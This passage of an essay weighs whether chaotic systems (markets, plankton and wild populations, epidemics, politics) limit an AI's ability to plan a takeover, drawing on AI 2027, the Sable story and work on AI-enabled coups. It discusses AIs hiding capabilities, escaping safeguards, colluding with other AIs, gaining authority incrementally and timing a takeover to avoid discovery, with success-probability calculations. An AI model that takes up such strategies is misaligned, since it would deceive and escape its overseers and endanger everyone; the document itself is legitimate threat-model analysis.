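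The AI's own funds set another limit. With a 51% chance of winning at even money, a bettor's capital grows fastest in the long run if each stake is about 2% of it. Much larger stakes eventually shrink it, because recovering from a loss takes a larger percentage gain than the percentage lost. Someone trying to seize power usually can't divide the risk into such small bets. Building influence gradually would spread the risk over many smaller steps but give other people time to react.

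### Trading and selling

Some AI forecasters already seem to make money from their predictions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said their company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. These are the founders' own accounts, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

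Such growth can't continue for long. The first AI multiplied its money by about 57,000. Another seven months at that rate would turn $2 million into about $114 billion, but the AI would run out of people willing to take the other side of its bets well before then.

Most AI forecasters don't do better than the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, many of them AI systems, which received the market price before answering. Among those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than they would have by repeating the price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none did reliably better. These results suggest that opportunities to beat the market are scarce, but they don't prove the founders wrong, since a trader can ignore most questions and bet only when a price looks badly mistaken.

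Selling products can earn money without requiring the seller to predict what a market will do next. A trader who profits from a better forecast usually does so at another trader's expense, and that trader will try to stop it happening again, whereas a customer who buys useful software wants the seller to keep making it. The seller may have to compete on price, but it can try a product on a few hundred people, see whether they pay and change it before investing more.

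Suppose an AI company has a million paying customers, each with an independent 3% chance of leaving in a given month. The company can't predict who will leave, but it can expect to lose about 30,000 customers that month, with a standard deviation of about 170. A recession or a better rival could still make many leave at once.

The engineering route can therefore raise money without long-range price forecasts. But banks can freeze the seller's accounts, and a government can ban its product, in which case the seller would lose every customer in that country at once.

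## Ecosystems and epidemics

Of the four domains in the argument from chaos, ecosystems have the best evidence of chaos in the strict sense, because biologists can keep a community of small organisms under constant conditions and count them for years. In the 1970s Robert May showed that even a single species that breeds fast when scarce and dies back when crowded could in theory fluctuate chaotically without any outside disturbance. Ecologists have argued since then about how often real populations do so.

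### A tank of Baltic plankton

Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, studied a laboratory tank that held 90 litres of water from the Baltic Sea. They counted the ten groups of organisms in its food web, from bacteria and algae to small crustaceans, twice a week for 2,319 days. The populations rose and fell by several powers of ten, even though external conditions, including temperature and the daily cycle of light, stayed the same.

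A computer model fitted to the counts explained 70 to 90% of the variation in most groups a few days ahead, but its forecasts were much worse at 15 to 30 days. To measure how quickly errors grew, Benincà and colleagues found times when the community had been in nearly the same state and tracked how far the records diverged afterwards. The Lyapunov exponent was about 0.057 per day, so small differences doubled roughly every 12 days. Random noise could also have pushed the records apart, so they calculated the exponent again from a fitted model of the food web. That gave 0.04 per day, and even the low end of the estimate, 0.03, was above zero.

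The horizon is only slightly longer than the one for weather, even though errors in the tank grow slowly. An error growing at 0.057 per day increases only three- to sixfold in 20 to 30 days, so the forecasts must start from fairly crude information. Starting estimates ten times as precise would add about 40 days by the formula for the prediction horizon, if random disturbances didn't spoil the forecast first. Better measurement would help much more here than it does in pinball.

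Even a simple ecosystem can be chaotic. *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* reports chaos in just two types of *E. coli* living through alternating periods of plenty and starvation.

### Chaos in wild populations

By the mid-1990s many ecologists had concluded that chaos was rare outside the laboratory, since only about a tenth of population records seemed to show it. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Chaos Found to Lurk in Ecosystems* (2022) describes how Tanya Rogers, Bethany Johnson and Stephan Munch reexamined the question using 172 records. Earlier studies had mostly assumed that a population's next size depends only on its present size. The three researchers let it depend on as many as six earlier counts, which can reflect predators, rainfall and other unrecorded influences. They then estimated how fast similar histories diverged, and classed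 34% of the records as chaotic. When they allowed only one earlier count, the share fell to about 10%.

| Group | Chaotic share of records |
|---|---|
| Phytoplankton (plant-like plankton) | 81% |
| Zooplankton (animal plankton) | 77% |
| Insects | 43% |
| Bony fishes | 29% |
| Birds | 18% |
| Mammals | 16% |

On simulated populations, the method missed 29% of the chaotic ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. If its error rates were the same on real populations, about 45% of them would actually be chaotic. But 33 of the 34 plankton records came from one location, so they may all reflect the same few processes. When the researchers treated each of their 57 locations as one system, 21% were chaotic.

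For a planner, how quickly chaos makes a system unpredictable matters as much as how common chaos is. Benincà and colleagues found that plankton numbers became unpredictable after 5 to 15 generations, and they suggest that many other food webs may be similar. The same range would be three to nine days for diatoms, algae whose generations last about 15 hours, and 25 to 75 years for wolves, whose generations last almost five years. Even if wolf numbers are chaotic, the chaos may be too slow to upset a ten-year plan.

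Two ecologists who were not involved, Aaron King and George Sugihara, told Quanta Magazine that people shouldn't put too much faith in such models. King's reason is that the classical idea of chaos assumes a system's statistics stay the same, while climate change keeps shifting them.

In *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective*, Lindström (2026) questions more generally whether population counts can reveal nonlinearity, which chaos requires. He simulated microbes that followed a known nonlinear growth law. Even with several hundred counts, standard tests could not reliably distinguish this law from a simpler linear one unless the population fell unusually low. The wild records were shorter, with 30 to 197 counts each. But Lindström's microbes stay near a steady level, where almost any growth law looks like a straight line. Chaotic populations swing widely, which should make their nonlinearity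 easier to detect. His result is therefore a better reason to distrust a finding of no chaos than a finding of chaos.

### Steadier totals

Chaos is much less common in plankton records when species are counted together. Rogers, Munch and colleagues (2023), in *Intermittent instability is widespread in plankton communities*, analysed monthly records from 17 lakes and 4 marine sites. They found chaos in 52% of the records for single species or similarly narrow groups, 42% of those for broader groups such as small crustaceans of one type, and 7% of those for all the phytoplankton or all the zooplankton at a site. These totals were also easier to predict. Instability was most common in spring, when plankton grow fastest.

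Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024), in *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species*, found something similar in a mathematical model. Each species is rare for long periods and abundant for short ones, in an order that looks random, but the proportions of rare and abundant species in the community stay the same.

### Forecasting from earlier counts

Munch also makes forecasts from earlier counts, using a method called empirical dynamic modelling, in which past observations stand in for unmeasured variables. Van Nostrand interviews him and Rogers about the method in *Chaos Theory in Ecology*.

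Suppose this year's prey equals 100 minus 0.4 times last year's fish, and next year's fish will equal half of this year's fish plus this year's prey. A biologist who counts only fish can then use last year's count to work out this year's prey and predict next year's fish. If there are 100 fish this year and there were 150 last year, there are 40 prey now and there will be 90 fish next year. If there were 50 fish last year, there are 80 prey now and there will be 130 fish next year.

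Munch doesn't need any such equation, because his models learn from the record what usually followed counts like the latest ones. A theorem gives a sufficient number of observations, which is 11 for a system with 50 variables that settles into a pattern of motion with only five dimensions.

Tsai, Munch and colleagues, in *Predicting nonlinear dynamics of short-lived penaeid shrimp species*, applied the method to brown and white shrimp in the Gulf of Mexico. Their year-ahead predictions correlated with survey catches at an average of 0.86 for brown shrimp and 0.75 for white shrimp, and did somewhat worse on years left out of the fitting. Shrimp numbers fluctuate wildly, and biologists had attributed much of this to random changes in the environment. Munch says that for species like these he gets two or three times the predictability of standard models, but Van Nostrand rates the method "unproven"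 in practice because a long trial in shrimp management will not produce results until 2041. The method recovers short-range predictability that other models treat as noise, but it does not remove the prediction horizon.

### Keeping food and climate systems working

An actor seeking dominance might want working food and climate systems, a particular outcome in some living system, or damage to its opponents. Chaos is the biggest obstacle to getting a particular outcome.

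Feeding people depends mainly on the total amount of food available. Farmers replace complicated food webs with a few crops that they can watch and water, and stored grain makes up for bad harvests. The world usually holds cereal stocks equal to about 30% of annual use, so a harvest 5% below that year's needs would use up about a sixth of them. Similarly, climate scientists can project average temperatures over decades without forecasting the weather, because those averages depend on how much energy the Earth absorbs and gives off.

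Totals can still collapse under steady pressure. In 1992 Canada closed its cod fishery off Newfoundland after decades of overfishing, and it didn't reopen the main commercial fishery until 2024. Overfishing and scientists' overestimates of the number of fish are enough to explain the collapse without chaos.

### Steering a living system

Getting a living system into a chosen state is much harder. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* re-examines classic laboratory cultures of a microscopic predator and its prey. Cultures that started with similar numbers of each species often diverged quickly, so someone who got the desired result in one culture couldn't count on getting it in the next.

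Feedback can overcome this in a laboratory. In 2001 Robert Desharnais and colleagues reported that they had calmed chaotic populations of flour beetles by adding a few adults whenever a population entered a particularly sensitive state. Adding adults at other times didn't have this effect. This is the kind of closed-loop control that Ott and colleagues proposed, and it worked because the researchers could count every beetle and had a good model.

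Fisheries managers have far worse information and cruder tools. They can still do better than a fixed quota by adjusting the catch limit as the population changes. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Applying empirical dynamic modeling to fisheries management* describes a companion method that Munch developed for this. In his simulations, such policies typically raised the sustainable catch by 10 to 50%. But a manager who sets one catch limit a year can't control algae that multiply in hours. Living things also evolve, which can undo a controller's work much as an opponent would.

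Biological control, the use of one species to suppress another, has a mixed record. In the 1920s Australia imported a South American moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun huge areas of farmland. The caterpillars destroyed most of the cactus within about a decade. In 1935 scientists working for sugar growers in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles damaging the crop. The toads did little to the beetles and spread across northern Australia.

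The moth greatly reduced the amount of cactus, a broad goal that didn't require anyone to predict how many plants would survive in a given field. Its effects in Australia were also easier to predict than the toad's because it has a narrow diet, while a toad eats almost anything it can swallow.

### Harm without a chosen course

Causing damage is easier than bringing about a chosen outcome, because many different courses of events count as damage. Biologists couldn't predict exactly when cane toads would reach a particular valley, but they expected the poisonous toads to kill northern quolls, small predators that try to eat them, so in 2003 they moved some quolls to islands without toads.

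Nobody can rely on an introduced species to do great harm. By an old rule of thumb in invasion biology, about one in ten introduced species becomes established and one in ten of those becomes a pest, though later studies have often found higher rates. People can also respond to an invasion. Lindström notes that large populations are very unlikely to die out by themselves, so the general rule is to act against invasive species and diseases as soon as anyone detects them.

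Epidemics show the same difference between direction and path. Early on, a forecast depends heavily on R, the average number of people that each case infects. Suppose there are 100 cases and each round of infection takes five days. After 30 days, or six rounds, an R of 1.4 gives about 750 new cases per round, while an R of 1.6 gives nearly 1,700. The epidemic grows in both forecasts, but the second figure is more than twice the first. If public health measures reduce R to 0.8 from the start, new cases fall to about 26 per round over the same 30 days.

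All of this involves only an uncertain growth rate, not chaos. Over longer periods, chaos may matter too. *Chaos in disease outbreaks among prey* models a predator and two prey species, one of which suffers from a disease, and shows that their interaction can make outbreaks chaotic. Chaos could therefore explain why animal epidemics are hard to predict, but the model doesn't show that it does.

Forecasts of epidemics also fail because people change their behaviour. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have about 550,000 reported cases of Ebola by late January if nothing changed. Aid workers arrived, communities changed how they buried the dead, and the whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. The forecast was conditional, so the lower total doesn't make it wrong, but it was a poor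 guide to what would happen.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of teams. Their errors in predicting deaths were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead. Combining the teams' forecasts gave the most consistently accurate results, but nobody could have used the combined forecasts to plan around the course of the pandemic a year later.

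An actor that wanted only to cause damage would not need to predict an epidemic's course. But damage alone would not give it a decisive strategic advantage, and survivors would test, isolate, vaccinate and look for whoever was responsible. Their response would be hard to predict because it would depend on their strategic choices as well as on biology.

### Blowback

Harm to an ecosystem can also hurt whoever caused it. In 1958 the Chinese government told people to kill sparrows because the birds ate grain. Sparrows also eat insects, which then multiplied and attacked the crops. The government dropped sparrows from its list of pests in 1960, during a famine that the campaign had made worse. Effects can appear far away and much later, too. The moth that cleared Australia's prickly pear was later released in the Caribbean, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti.

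An AI that relied on people to run power stations, mines and chip factories would have a similar problem, because it couldn't predict whether a crop failure or an epidemic would spare the workers it needed. This unpredictability would give it a reason not to interfere with living systems, just as the threat of retaliation deters an attacker who has something to lose.

This restraint would weaken as the AI replaced people with its own machines. Robots don't catch diseases or need harvests, so an AI that could maintain and replace all its own equipment would bear few of the biological consequences, however unpredictable they were. But it would be hard for the AI to test whether it could manage without people while they were still running the grid and making spare parts, and being wrong about this could shut it down.

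## Whether the chaotic steps can be avoided

Nobody can forecast a war, an election or an epidemic in detail far ahead. To conclude that an AI couldn't reliably plan its way to dominance, the argument from chaos needs three further claims about such events. Its defenders tend to argue for the first and assume the other two:

1. Every route to dominance contains a chaotic step, meaning one in war, politics, markets or an ecosystem.
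2. That step requires a detailed forecast.
3. Failure at that step is final.

Suppose an AI needs a city's permission to build a power station. The council's vote may depend on a quarrel between two members that no outsider knows about, so the step is chaotic. But the AI could apply to ten cities and improve its offer after each refusal, without forecasting any particular vote. A refusal would delay the AI by a few months, and would be final only if the application revealed what the AI was planning.

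Bostrom's six superpowers show where chaotic domains come in:

| Superpower | Main work | Where a chaotic domain comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming and computer experiments | Buying chips and electricity |
| Technology research | Design and laboratory tests | Making and using the product |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting software flaws | The victims' response once they notice |
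| Economic productivity | Producing and selling goods and services | Markets, and governments that can ban the seller |
| Social manipulation | Persuading people | From the start |
| Strategizing | Planning against opponents | From the start |

It is uncertain how much the first row depends on markets. Barak and Edelman argue that if stronger AI comes mainly from more computing power, an AI would improve itself mostly by acquiring resources and secondarily by research.

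An AI could also choose its mix of activities. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that divides its efforts among software, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. The first three are mostly engineering, but he doesn't suggest that the country could succeed without relationship building and statecraft.

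Some chaotic steps are optional. Barak and Edelman say a takeover might require setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing. An AI with enough money and equipment might never need to win an election, but it would still need people not to stop it.

### Three scenarios

Three publications from 2025 describe takeovers in enough detail to sort their steps.

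*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company's researchers find signs that their most advanced AI is working against them, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, which becomes a trusted adviser to the US government and runs a huge programme of robot factories. The successor then makes a secret deal with China's leading AI, and the system that replaces them both kills almost everyone in 2030.

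In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists the story's main steps. Sable gets around its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, runs the copy unmonitored, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then makes itself far more intelligent, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and launches space probes.

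*AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how people might seize power with the help of AI. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Developers might build AI systems with secret loyalties. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

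| Who seeks power | Engineering | Closed-loop control | Open-loop forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's AIs | Designing successors, weapons, robots and factories | Winning officials' trust, managing construction | That the committee won't shut the AI down, and that neither country will attack during the build-up |
| Sable | Escaping, improving itself, building microscopic factories and power plants | Running hidden copies, influencing the company's later models | That a pandemic will weaken people but spare what Sable needs, and that nobody will blame an AI |
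| Coup leaders | Building loyal AI systems and military robots | Replacing staff and weakening checks on power gradually | That the public, remaining officials and foreign governments will give in |

Seven of the nine steps on Kraus's list are mainly engineering, either writing software or making things, which fits the engineering argument. The exceptions are the laboratories and the pandemic. But all three scenarios also have an entry in the last column, so they support the claim that every route contains a chaotic step.

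In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on one such step, a committee vote on whether to keep using the AI. If two members had voted the other way, the company would have stopped using it. In a second ending, which starts from the same meeting, people stay in control. A better-hidden AI might have avoided the vote, but this one was already under suspicion and could not be sure of the result.

Coups suggest that people can get through chaotic steps without detailed forecasts, though not reliably. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010. About half succeeded, and each of those gave the plotters control of only one country.

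The scenarios are weaker evidence than the coups, because their writers decided how every uncertain event turned out. A scenario can show that a whole route makes sense, but not how likely it is. *AI 2027* compares guessing the strategy of such a capable AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and its writers explored many other branches while drafting it.

### Five uncertain steps

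In *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any detailed story is improbable, because a few plausible choices are enough to make a particular path very unlikely. But they argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path, because many paths may lead to it. *Why did you pick this setup?*, another part of the supplement, describes Sable's route as an arbitrary choice among many.

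Whether this works depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a plan has five steps, and each relies on a forecast with a 60% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

Now suppose the planner gets three independent tries at each step. The chance that at least one try works is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and the chance of completing all five steps is

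0.936⁵ ≈ 72%

If a single visible failure ends the attempt, the extra tries are worthless and the chance falls back to 8%. In between, the result depends on how often other people notice a failure and put a stop to the plan:

| Chance that a failure ends the attempt | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 100% | 8% |

Better forecasts help less than extra tries. If a superhuman forecaster raised the chance of success at each step of a five-step plan from 60% to 90% but had only one try per step, the plan would work 59% of the time. A mediocre forecaster with a 60% chance per try and three safe tries at each step would succeed 72% of the time. Removing chaotic steps also helps. With one try per step, cutting the plan from five 60% steps to two would raise its chance of success from 8% to 36%.

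The "many paths" argument is much stronger if the AI can replace a failed step and carry on than if it has to start again. If it has to start again, three separate five-step plans, each with about an 8% chance of success, give only about a 22% chance that at least one works. Reaching 90% would take 29 such plans.

All of these figures depend on the attempts being independent of each other. If the public has turned against AI, three attempts to win political support may all fail for that one reason.

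### What rivals can do during the build-up

The strongest argument that politics is unavoidable is that data centres, power stations and robot factories take months or years to build. During that time, other people can bargain with the builder, regulate the project, sabotage it or attack it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make this case about states. They point out that satellites can detect large AI projects and argue that rivals "will not sit by" while one country moves towards dominance. A country that feared for its survival could sabotage the leader's project or strike first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea against critics and expect capable countries to threaten sabotage before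 a rival's lead becomes insurmountable.

The builder could protect its sites by hardening them, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that hardened sites take three to five times as long to build. xAI built a data centre in 122 days. At that rate, a hardened version would take 12 to 20 months, which would give rivals another 8 to 16 months to act.

The best forecasters can still make useful political predictions about 300 days ahead, while experts' accuracy falls towards chance at around five years. An ordinary data centre can be built within 300 days, but a hardened one takes longer. In *AI 2027*, more than two and a half years pass between the committee's vote and the takeover. Forecasting whether a rival will attack is probably harder than these averages suggest, because no country has ever faced this decision.

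The pressure to act would be greatest just before the leader pulled ahead. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers a case in which everyone knows that the United States will have superintelligence three months before China. China would have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something drastic, such as bombing American data centres, though the same pressure might produce a deal. In the AI 2027 scenario, American officials ask for plans to attack Chinese data centres, and Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. Neither attack takes place, but either one could have made the rest of the story very different.

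This case is strong against a government that openly races for dominance, but weaker against an AI inside a company that its own government trusts. Rivals might see the company's buildings without knowing what the AI intended. They would also have to judge which advance would be decisive, and software improvements are much harder to see from a satellite than a new power station.

### Secrecy and speed

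An AI might try to finish before anyone reacts, by hiding its work or doing it quickly.

Sable hides its abilities as well as its actions. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but chooses not to because success would attract too much attention.

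Kraus finds the secrecy in the book implausible. Intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He expects people in a world with such capable AI to be much more alert, since they would already have seen job losses, deepfake scams and other visible disruptions. In *AI 2027*, secrecy partly fails. Researchers discover that adding random noise to the AI improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been using its intelligence to do them badly. They warn about this, and someone leaks the warning to the press.

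Software is also easier to hide than industry. A stolen copy of a program can run on rented computers, but a robot factory needs land, electricity and deliveries. Hiding the factory would mean giving up much of its trade. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy would double in about a year by itself, and trading with people makes it grow faster.

Speed helps by shortening the period an AI has to forecast. OpenBrain's AI thinks about 50 times as fast as a person, so its copies do roughly a year of research every week. If a whole plan took three weeks, ordinary political forecasts might be good enough, and a government could still be arranging its first meetings when the plan was complete.

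But an AI that thinks faster still has to wait for concrete to set. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI Sable avoids most of the limits on automation by inventing microscopic factories. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they still describe the story as slow compared with other plausible ones. Kraus answers that such factories might be very hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people. Without them, speed gives an AI a large advantage in planning and software but a much smaller one in construction.

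### Gaining consent by being useful

An AI that people want to help has less need for secrecy or speed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's later AI rejects an open coup as too risky because people could probably still switch it off. Instead, it gains authority by giving good advice, designing popular products and helping with defence research. Officials come to depend on it, and governments waive regulations so that it can build faster.

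None of this requires extraordinary persuasion. The writers think the story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe people gradually handing authority to AI because it is useful.

The AI asks for a little more authority, sees how people respond and adjusts its next request, which is closed-loop control applied to politics. A refusal does it little harm, because a useful assistant might also ask for more responsibility. The AI's route still goes through politics, but it doesn't need detailed forecasts, such as the result of a vote three years ahead, and it can recover from most failures.

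This reply deals with rivals better than the others do, because the people best placed to stop the AI also benefit from it. But trust can disappear suddenly, and the AI could lose authority it had spent years acquiring after a scandal, a serious accident or a change of government. In the scenario, fear of China keeps American officials from slowing down, and without that rivalry they might have been more careful. A foreign government also has little reason to trust an AI that is making its opponent stronger.

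### Rivals can't see far ahead either

Rivals face the same chaos. A government thinking of bombing the leader's data centre may hesitate because it can't be sure that the attack will work, that it won't start a larger war or that the leader doesn't have another data centre elsewhere. Bostrom's example of American nuclear superiority after 1945 fits this pattern, since the Soviet Union built its own bomb and did not attack.

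However, random shocks are more likely to help the rivals of an actor seeking dominance than the actor itself. The actor needs one particular result, while its rivals will accept any of the many results in which nobody dominates.

Delay can also help the leader. If the leader is growing faster than everyone else, its margin increases each month that rivals hesitate. Rivals therefore get the most protection from chaos if they act early, when they know least about whether they need to act.

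### People with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals of its own and people who use AI for shorter tasks, not between AI and humanity, as it is usually pictured. They imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. If AI is most useful for work that someone can check fairly soon, both companies get most of AI's benefit.

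Edelman extended this argument on the forum LessWrong, where he comments as benedelman. He asked why an AI without superhuman long-term planning would be more likely to take over than people with AI tools, since some people also have goals that world domination would serve. He argued that deterrence and cooperation could hold back a hostile AI as they hold back hostile people, provided it wasn't much more capable than its human-run opponents.

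This is a serious problem for the engineering argument, which needs one side to have a large margin. If every major government has AI engineers of similar quality, engineering skill doesn't give any of them that margin.

One possible answer is that the AI tools might not stay loyal. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal at the expense of both countries. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar, because they think nobody will know how to keep such systems on humanity's side. When a critic suggested that defending AIs might join a takeover, Edelman asked whether the critic was assuming that those systems also had long-term goals. Kraus adds that AI systems may not need to be perfectly aligned with human interests to avoid conspiring on a large scale. This disagreement is about the goals of AI systems and has little to do with chaos.

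Human supervision could also be too slow. Suppose an AI finishes a task in an hour and then waits 24 hours for a person to approve it. An unsupervised AI would do 25 tasks in the same time. But if only one task in 20 needs approval, 20 tasks take 44 hours with supervision and 20 hours without, so the unsupervised AI is only 2.2 times as fast. People could keep up fairly well if they knew which decisions to check.

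A third answer is that one AI may get far ahead before others have anything comparable. Edelman's argument allows for this, since he limits it to cases where the gap in capability isn't large. He also concedes that there is little good evidence about how much intelligence helps with long-term planning, which is a major source of his uncertainty. Even if smarter leaders perform better, he thinks human leaders might get the same benefit from good AI advice.

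Davidson and colleagues worry that if people with AI are as capable of taking over as an AI acting alone, some of those people may try. A coup has traditionally needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. Obedient AI systems could do the work of these people, which would remove many of the human decisions that make coups hard to predict.

### Taking power and holding it

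Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the first country to gain a decisive lead might keep it for a long time. Holding power seems to require more prediction than taking it, because holding it lasts longer. A ruler with a 1% chance of losing power each year has about a 61% chance of still ruling after 50 years. If the yearly risk is 5%, that chance falls to about 8%.

A ruler can hold power without a 50-year forecast by repeatedly looking for opposition and responding to it. A dominant actor would also meet the conditions for control much better than a challenger does, because it could watch people closely, act quickly and take away its opponents' means of fighting back. Holding power therefore probably requires less forecasting than gaining it, but the control can never lapse for long.

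This gives an AI a reason to strengthen its position before it does anything openly hostile. The AI in the last part of *AI 2027* waits unusually long for this reason. But people may discover an AI's intentions while it waits. Suppose a takeover would succeed 90% of the time today and 99% of the time in a year, and that discovery would end the attempt. If the chance of discovery during that year is 5%, waiting raises the overall chance of success to about 94%. If the chance of discovery is 10%, waiting lowers the overall chance of success to about 89%.

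Human rulers grow old, and their own generals sometimes overthrow them. An AI wouldn't age and might not need generals, but it would have to make sure that its successors and copies kept its goals. In the story, OpenBrain's AI solves this problem when it designs its successor. The task is mostly technical, but an AI that got it wrong might not find out until the successor was in charge.

A person who seized power with AI could be in a weaker position than either. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that the coup leader would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. By then, the AI might be able to take power for itself.
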